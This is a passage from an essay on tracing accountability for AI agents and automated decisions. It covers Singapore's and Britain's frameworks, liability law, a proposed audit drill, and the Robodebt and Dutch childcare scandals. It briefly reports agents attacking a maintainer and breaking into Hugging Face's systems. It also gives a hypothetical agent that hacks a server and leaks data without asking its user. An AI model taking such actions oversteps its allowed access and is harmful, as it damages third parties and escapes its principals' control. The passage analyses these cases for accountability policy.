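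Authenticated delegation would have helped if the code-sharing site had required agents to present a token. The maintainer could have complained to the site or the identity provider, either of which could have contacted the operator that day. The operator's name needn't have been public. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, such as that a verified person is behind an agent. But an operator could avoid the check by running an agent through an ordinary human account. A site strict enough to prevent that would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

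In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was an identifiable company to question, but for two months OpenAI didn't understand the unauthorised traffic its engineers had seen, so it could have given only an incomplete answer, however willing it was. A complete accountability chain would let Hugging Face trace the break-in to whoever approved that use of the agents and set their permissions, and question that person.

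### Whether proposed rules reach a person

Singapore has done some of the most detailed work on who should answer for AI agents. In May 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of its framework for agents, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA states that humans must remain accountable, and asks organisations to define responsibilities internally and with their suppliers. It also suggests checking whether human oversight still works, for instance by tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond.

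The framework is guidance, so ignoring it doesn't break a law. Its summary calls for clear responsibilities for "different stakeholders", which a company could meet by naming a department. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), explains that organisations make humans accountable by defining points that require human approval. This identifies a person, but it may be the wrong one. Someone who approves a £500 payment answers for that payment, just as an underwriter answers for one refusal, but somebody else decided to give the agent access to the bank account.

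*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says that users should have enough information to hold the organisation accountable. Outsiders would therefore question the organisation, which would decide internally who answers. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, took a similar position. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that she thought it "too early" to settle liability for an agent's mistakes, but said that consumer protection law still applied and that companies must assign internal roles.

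British rules hold individuals accountable for AI agents only in some sectors. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on agents assigns responsibility to the company, not to a person within it. The Financial Conduct Authority's planned framework for agents would apply in finance, where senior managers are already personally accountable. If a lender used an agent to negotiate repayments, the regulator could question the senior manager responsible for that business. The new framework would be most useful if it defined reasonable steps for a manager who has approved an agent's limits but none of its individual actions.

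IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026, deals with who should pay under civil law and leaves out criminal law and other regulation. It draws on meetings of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community and makes no specific policy recommendations. The group listed seven kinds of participant: model developers, tool providers, platform providers, the companies that build agents, deployers, end users and affected third parties. Most members thought existing contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, although a claimant might find it hard to prove what went wrong.

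*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by the chief technology officer of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gives an example of a hard case. A user tells an agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. A server holding the data it needs is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into it and leaks other people's information. Its reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

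To win a negligence claim, someone whose data leaked would have to show each of the following:

- The defendant owed them a duty of care. The model's developer may never have heard of them or of the company whose server the agent attacked.
- The defendant was careless. This is difficult if every company had followed accepted safety practices.
- The carelessness caused the loss. The cause might be the user's instruction, the deployer's safety rules or the model's training.
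- The loss was not too remote. A court might find it hard to say that anyone could have foreseen a cyberattack when the task was to book a class.

The column compares this with *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about a trading program that made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had intended, which worked because the program always followed its instructions exactly. An agent can choose a step that neither its programmer nor its user had considered, so a court would learn much less about that step from their intentions.

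Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so the claimant wouldn't have to prove fault and could leave the companies to argue about how much each should pay. IMDA notes that this could create liability without clear limits and reduce the incentive to behave well. The column goes further and argues that a company would have no reason to test its agent properly if it had to pay either way.

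Under strict liability, testing an agent still saves a company money as long as it prevents harm. If each incident costs £50,000, a company whose poorly tested agent causes ten incidents pays £500,000, while one whose well-tested agent causes two pays £100,000. The incentive to test is weaker when testing wouldn't have prevented the incident, or when the company is too small to pay. Strict liability also has the same accountability weakness as the EU's product liability rules, since a company can pay without anyone explaining its decision.

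The law on animals suggests a middle course. A professional interviewed for Nguyen and colleagues' study pointed out that someone bitten by a dog sues the owner, not the dog. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, liable without proof of fault. For an ordinary dog, strict liability generally depends on whether the keeper knew about the trait that caused the harm. If a child under 16 owns the animal, the head of the household also counts as a keeper.

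Under a similar rule for agents, whoever runs an agent would be its keeper. The keeper of an agent that can move money or change other people's systems would be strictly liable from the start. The keeper of a more limited agent would become strictly liable once they knew it had a dangerous habit, such as making false claims to get discounts. This would give keepers a reason to investigate the first warning signs, but it might tempt some not to look for them.

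When an agent acts for a private user, like the one who wanted the midnight class, the keeper would often be a person. For the charity or the lender, the keeper would be the organisation, which would still have to name Bell or Costa itself. The rule would have done little for the matplotlib maintainer until somebody found the operator, so it would work only if agents carried an identifier that could be traced to their keeper.

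## Testing the chain and tracing a failure

After an AI agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer, more than a week passed before anyone could identify its operator. An organisation can check in advance whether it would have the same trouble by picking some of its own AI outputs and trying to trace each one to a person. Food manufacturers run similar tests, called mock recalls, in which they choose a product and trace its ingredients back to the suppliers. Nobody seems to have published results from such a drill for AI systems, so the design below is a proposal.

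### The trace drill

Suppose an internal auditor runs the drill at the lender, where Joan Fletcher is now director of lending and answers for the model.

1. The auditor draws recent loan decisions at random.
2. She gives a colleague who doesn't work with the model only the letter that the applicant received.
3. The colleague follows the records from the letter to the person who approved this use of the model, and checks the dated role register to see who can stop it today.
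4. That person explains the approval, without notice or a briefing.
5. The same person suspends the system in a safe test.

The auditor should draw her sample from the letters sent to customers, because a sample from the model's log would miss any decision that wasn't logged. She should also sample each system separately. If the lender used a second AI tool for 600 hardship requests a year, alongside its 120,000 loan decisions, about three in four random samples of 60 from the combined set would contain no hardship requests.

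For the fourth step, she can start with the four questions for checking a chart, then ask Fletcher about the model's known faults, the advice Fletcher rejected, and what results would make Fletcher stop it. If Fletcher could only say that the committee had been satisfied, the drill would fail even though the trace had found the right name.

The safe test uses a copy of the model running on old applications. Fletcher calls the real duty number at an unexpected hour and gives the real instruction. The auditor steps in only at the end, to have the engineer switch off the copy instead of the live model. This tests whether IT operations will act on Fletcher's word, but not whether a forgotten second server would keep rejecting applicants. The lender should therefore also suspend the live model occasionally, at a quiet time with underwriters ready to take over.

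The results might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions traced to a person who could explain the approval and stop the model | 51 of 60 |
| Where the other nine ended | Four at a committee, three with no approval record, two at the supplier |
| Time to a name, in successful traces | Median 40 minutes, longest two days |
| Time from instruction to stop, in four tests | 6, 9, 11 and 190 minutes |

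The 190-minute stop test matters more than the ten-minute median because, at 330 decisions a day, the model would have made about 44 more decisions before it stopped. Where the traces ended is also more useful to know than the 85% success rate, since each ending needs a different repair. The lender can fix a missing approval record itself, but it may need to renegotiate a contract to trace an output past the supplier.

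### What the results can prove

A chain can fail often even when each of its links looks reliable. Suppose that 99% of the lender's decisions have a log entry showing the model version, 95% have an approval that covers that version and use, 90% have an approval that leads to a person still in the job or a successor who took it over, and 80% have a person who can actually stop the model. If these failures are independent, the share of decisions that reach someone who can act is:

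0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68

About 32% of the lender's decisions, or some 38,700 a year, would fail at one or more links in the chain. Raising the last link's success rate from 80% to 95% would increase the share that pass every link to about 80%, while perfecting the log would increase it only to 68.4%.

Independence means that a failure at one link makes failure at another no more or less likely. Real failures often coincide. For example, a hastily launched system may lack both an approval and anyone able to stop it. If every decision that failed at an earlier link also failed at the last one, 80% would reach a person. If no decision failed at more than one link, only 64% would. The auditor can avoid assuming independence by measuring each link's success rate only among the traces that reached that link, then multiplying the rates to get the exact share that reached a person.

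The second calculation concerns how much a clean drill proves. If 5% of all decisions were untraceable, the chance that 59 random traces would all succeed is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

A drill of 59 traces would therefore have no failures less than one time in 20 if the failure rate were 5% or more. That is the meaning of "about 95% confidence" when an auditor reports, after 59 successes, that the failure rate is below 5%. The probability that the rate is below 5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand. If one trace fails, she needs 93 traces in total to support the same claim. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, she needs 299 traces without a failure.

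Even a rate just under 5% would leave nearly 6,000 untraceable decisions a year. The calculation also assumes that every decision was equally likely to be selected, that the traces were independent, and that the auditor judged each one correctly. If all 59 letters came from the same week, they are weak evidence about the rest of the year. The letters may also all lead to one approval record, so the drill would have tested the lender's logs 59 times but Fletcher's explanation only once.

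### Robodebt

Two public scandals, neither involving generative AI, show how hard tracing can be when nobody has tested the chain. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. If they couldn't prove otherwise, the government would demand money back.

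A recipient who tried to trace such a debt would have got as far as the Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, and then the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The papers behind that approval were confidential. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that a document should no longer be kept secret just because it is called a Cabinet document.

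The Royal Commission got past the committee because it could compel evidence. It issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. This evidence let it trace a legal warning from person to person and find where it stopped being passed on.

The warning began in a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Its lawyers advised in November 2014 that averaging income did not comply with the law, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. That month David Mason, an acting director there, called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason in an email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received the warning in a briefing,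 which he signed. *Justice for Robodebt* quotes the briefing's statement that "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative".

Five weeks later, the proposal that went to the Cabinet committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, explains part of what happened in between. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging.

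The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission thought the evidence raised the question of whether he knew the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. His proposal was one of 51 in the social services budget, and ministers relied on summaries from the finance department and on a checklist that senior officials had signed. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought he was unlikely to have noticed that the proposal was inconsistent with the earlier briefing.

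That reasoning is persuasive about his honesty, but it describes a weak accountability chain. Cabinet's rules made ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they presented, yet in practice they had no time to check it and relied on a form.

Later warnings also failed to reach people who could act. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* recounts that the Royal Commission called the departments' in-house lawyers "remarkably passive" and was alarmed that they left legal advice in draft. One such draft, from the law firm Clayton Utz, never went to the head of Social Services, who said she learned of it only in November 2019. A 2017 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman might have exposed the problem, but the Royal Commission found that the resulting report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts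 over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make tracing easier. It recommended that departments attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, and that the checklist make clear who is giving what advice about which risk. It also recommended that officials who decide to leave advice in draft record why within three months.

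### What happened to the people involved

The Australian Public Service Commission announced in September 2024 that 12 of the 16 people referred to it had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. It named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of Human Services, who accounted for 25 of the breaches. It could not penalise either, because both had left the public service. For five years they must disclose the findings, if asked, when they seek government work. Only four people, who were still public servants, could be sanctioned. The recommended penalties were reprimands, fines and demotions, and one of the four retired before the penalty took effect.

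In 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six referrals it had received. An inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a new decision-maker reopened the matter. In March 2026, the commission found that two of the six people referred, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It said Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

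The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Witnesses made key admissions in its investigation, but a criminal court could not use those admissions. In their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the ministers Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek said the other investigations were also complete. Criminal charges therefore now seem unlikely.

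Public servants therefore had to explain themselves in detail, and much of what they said is public, but most of the people at fault faced little more than the findings. This was partly because the Royal Commission reported eight years after the scheme began, by which time many of those involved had retired or resigned. It recommended changing the law to make clear that the Public Service Commission could investigate former heads of departments, and parliament did so in August 2024.

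The victims waited even longer for compensation. The government cancelled or refunded the debts and distributed about A$112 million in 2022 under an earlier settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. Some will receive fixed payments by March 2027, but those who chose individual assessments may wait until mid-2028 or later.

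### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't show that they had paid the last €200 of childcare costs might have to repay all of it. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to choose which claims staff should check, and for years one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff were not told why the model had rated a claim high-risk.

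A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament and the administrative courts. This was largely fair, since parliament had passed a harsh law and the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it until 2019. But the outcome was also a typical example of the problem of many hands, in which every institution was at fault and no official had to answer for the scheme as a whole.

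The entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, but the ministers stayed on as caretakers through an election already due in March and the negotiations that followed. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and he led the next government too.

A few politicians faced more personal consequences. Menno Snel, the junior minister for taxation, had resigned in December 2019, although he had taken office after many of the disputed decisions. Eric Wiebes, who had held Snel's job earlier, left the government immediately in January 2021 instead of staying as a caretaker. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, and Dutch law generally protects state bodies from prosecution. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration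 €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, and the money stayed within the state.

Collective resignation is a real sanction, but it didn't require anyone to explain a particular decision. Ministers who had nothing to do with childcare benefits also faced the same sanction as those who had run the system.

Redress was more generous per person in the Netherlands than in Australia, though many parents waited years for it. Each parent whom the government recognised as a victim was entitled to have many debts cancelled and to receive at least €30,000, or more if they could show greater losses. The government later added payments of €2,000 to €10,000 for their children. About 70,000 parents applied, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Yet the Netherlands questioned individual officials less than Australia did, which suggests that neither good redress nor an accountability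 chain can replace the other.

### What made tracing possible

In both countries, someone had put the problem in writing early. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax administration, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the agency had acted wrongly in a case involving several hundred families and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

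The Australian inquiry could go further with its written evidence because it had months of hearings, a single commissioner with legal powers, and a mandate that let her refer individuals to other bodies. It also had a government willing to expose its predecessor's decisions. The Dutch committee was examining a government still in office and had much less time. Parents who tried to trace their own cases fared worst. In 2019 some asked the tax administration for their files and received page after page of blacked-out text.

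A company can't count on a royal commission, and few injured customers could afford the equivalent. But the most useful evidence in Australia was ordinary: dated emails, a signed briefing, and two versions of a proposal. The lender already keeps most of this for its lending model. It could also copy the inquiry's comparison of versions by having the auditor check whether warnings in the validation report appear in the summary that Fletcher and the board risk committee read.

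### Whether accountability makes people hide errors

A person who must answer for an error has a reason to conceal it. If naming Fletcher led her and her staff to report fewer faults, the lender could end up with a worse model despite having a perfect chart. When the Australian Public Service Commission decided not to name most of the people it found at fault, it had a related worry that fear of being named could make public servants less cooperative in future investigations.

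Aviation deals with this by separating accident investigation from punishment. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame should be separate. In the United States, the NTSB investigates crashes but can't suspend a pilot's licence, and courts can't use its reports of probable cause in lawsuits for damages.

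When an error doesn't cause an accident, American pilots can report it to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive any fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Denmark offers some of the clearest evidence that such protection increases reporting. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report errors confidentially and without punishment, while failing to report remained an offence. The Danish air traffic control service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. That jump exaggerates the effect because controllers began reporting many kinds of minor event. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other, a fairer comparison, rose from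 15 to between 40 and 50.

Controllers had probably been keeping quiet about most of these incidents, since it is very unlikely that Danish skies became three times as dangerous in a year. The figures don't show that the extra reporting made flying safer. Air travel has become much safer over the decades, but better aircraft, training and navigation also contributed, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from that of reporting.

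Robodebt illustrates the drawback of this approach. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could compel people to answer, so it learned things that a police interview might not have revealed. But those answers couldn't then be used to convict the people who gave them. An organisation that wants candid answers has to accept a similar trade-off.

The lender can protect people who report errors and still keep Fletcher answerable. Suppose a credit analyst raises the model's cut-off score from 610 to 640 by mistake and reports it the next morning. The lender could apply these rules:

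- The analyst faces no discipline for an honest mistake reported within 24 hours.
- Someone outside the analyst's line of management investigates, and managers can't use the analyst's statement against them.
- The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, recklessness or concealment. If the analyst noticed the mistake and hid it for a month, the lender could discipline them using its own logs.
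- Fletcher must explain to the board risk committee why one person could change the cut-off without a second check, and what she did once she knew.

Fletcher should get credit for reporting her own mistakes promptly, but she can't have the same immunity as the analyst. If she did, anyone could escape the forum's consequences by confessing first. The Australian Public Service Commission similarly treated people differently by seniority. It named the two former heads of the department because of their power and responsibilities, and left the others anonymous. Its commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, wrote that "the problem with mistakes is hiding and not acknowledging them".

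The arrangement is harder to run in a small organisation. At Ruth Bell's housing charity, which has six staff, the person investigating an error would probably sit next to the person who made it. The trustees could ask a neighbouring charity to receive reports, and Bell could receive that charity's reports in return.

### A route for the person affected

The people affected by a decision are often the first to notice an error, as the self-employed applicants were when the lender's model read their incomes as zero. They need to reach a human who can correct the decision. When an organisation makes certain significant decisions by purely automated means, EU data protection law gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The Royal Commission recommended that wherever the Australian government automates decisions, it should provide a clear path to review and a plain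 explanation of how the process works.

A formal route for challenging a decision isn't enough if people can't readily use it. Robodebt recipients could challenge a debt, but they had to disprove the system's unreliable calculation. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some needed payslips that were five or more years old. The Royal Commission recommended that officials generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. Otherwise, a person can lose rent money to repayments before they win the dispute.

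Those who reached a tribunal sometimes won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the issue into a more public forum, but the department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The people in those cases had their debts set aside, while the same letters kept going out to others. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish significant decisions of this kind, and that the departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

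The lender's refusal letter should give the telephone number of an underwriter with the authority to reverse the refusal. The applicant shouldn't have to know that a model was involved, what went wrong with it or who Fletcher is. The underwriter should be able to see the figures the model used and read them to the applicant, who will spot an income of zero faster than anyone at the lender. Fletcher should also see a daily count of reversals. When it reaches a set threshold, such as five for the same reason in a week, she must decide whether to suspend the model.

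The auditor can test this route too, by having a volunteer apply with a payslip that the model is known to misread and then complain about the refusal. She would record how long it took to reach someone who could change the decision, whether they did, and whether the reason appeared in Fletcher's count the next day. If the volunteer got the loan but the count stayed at zero, the next applicant with the same kind of payslip would have to go through the same complaint.
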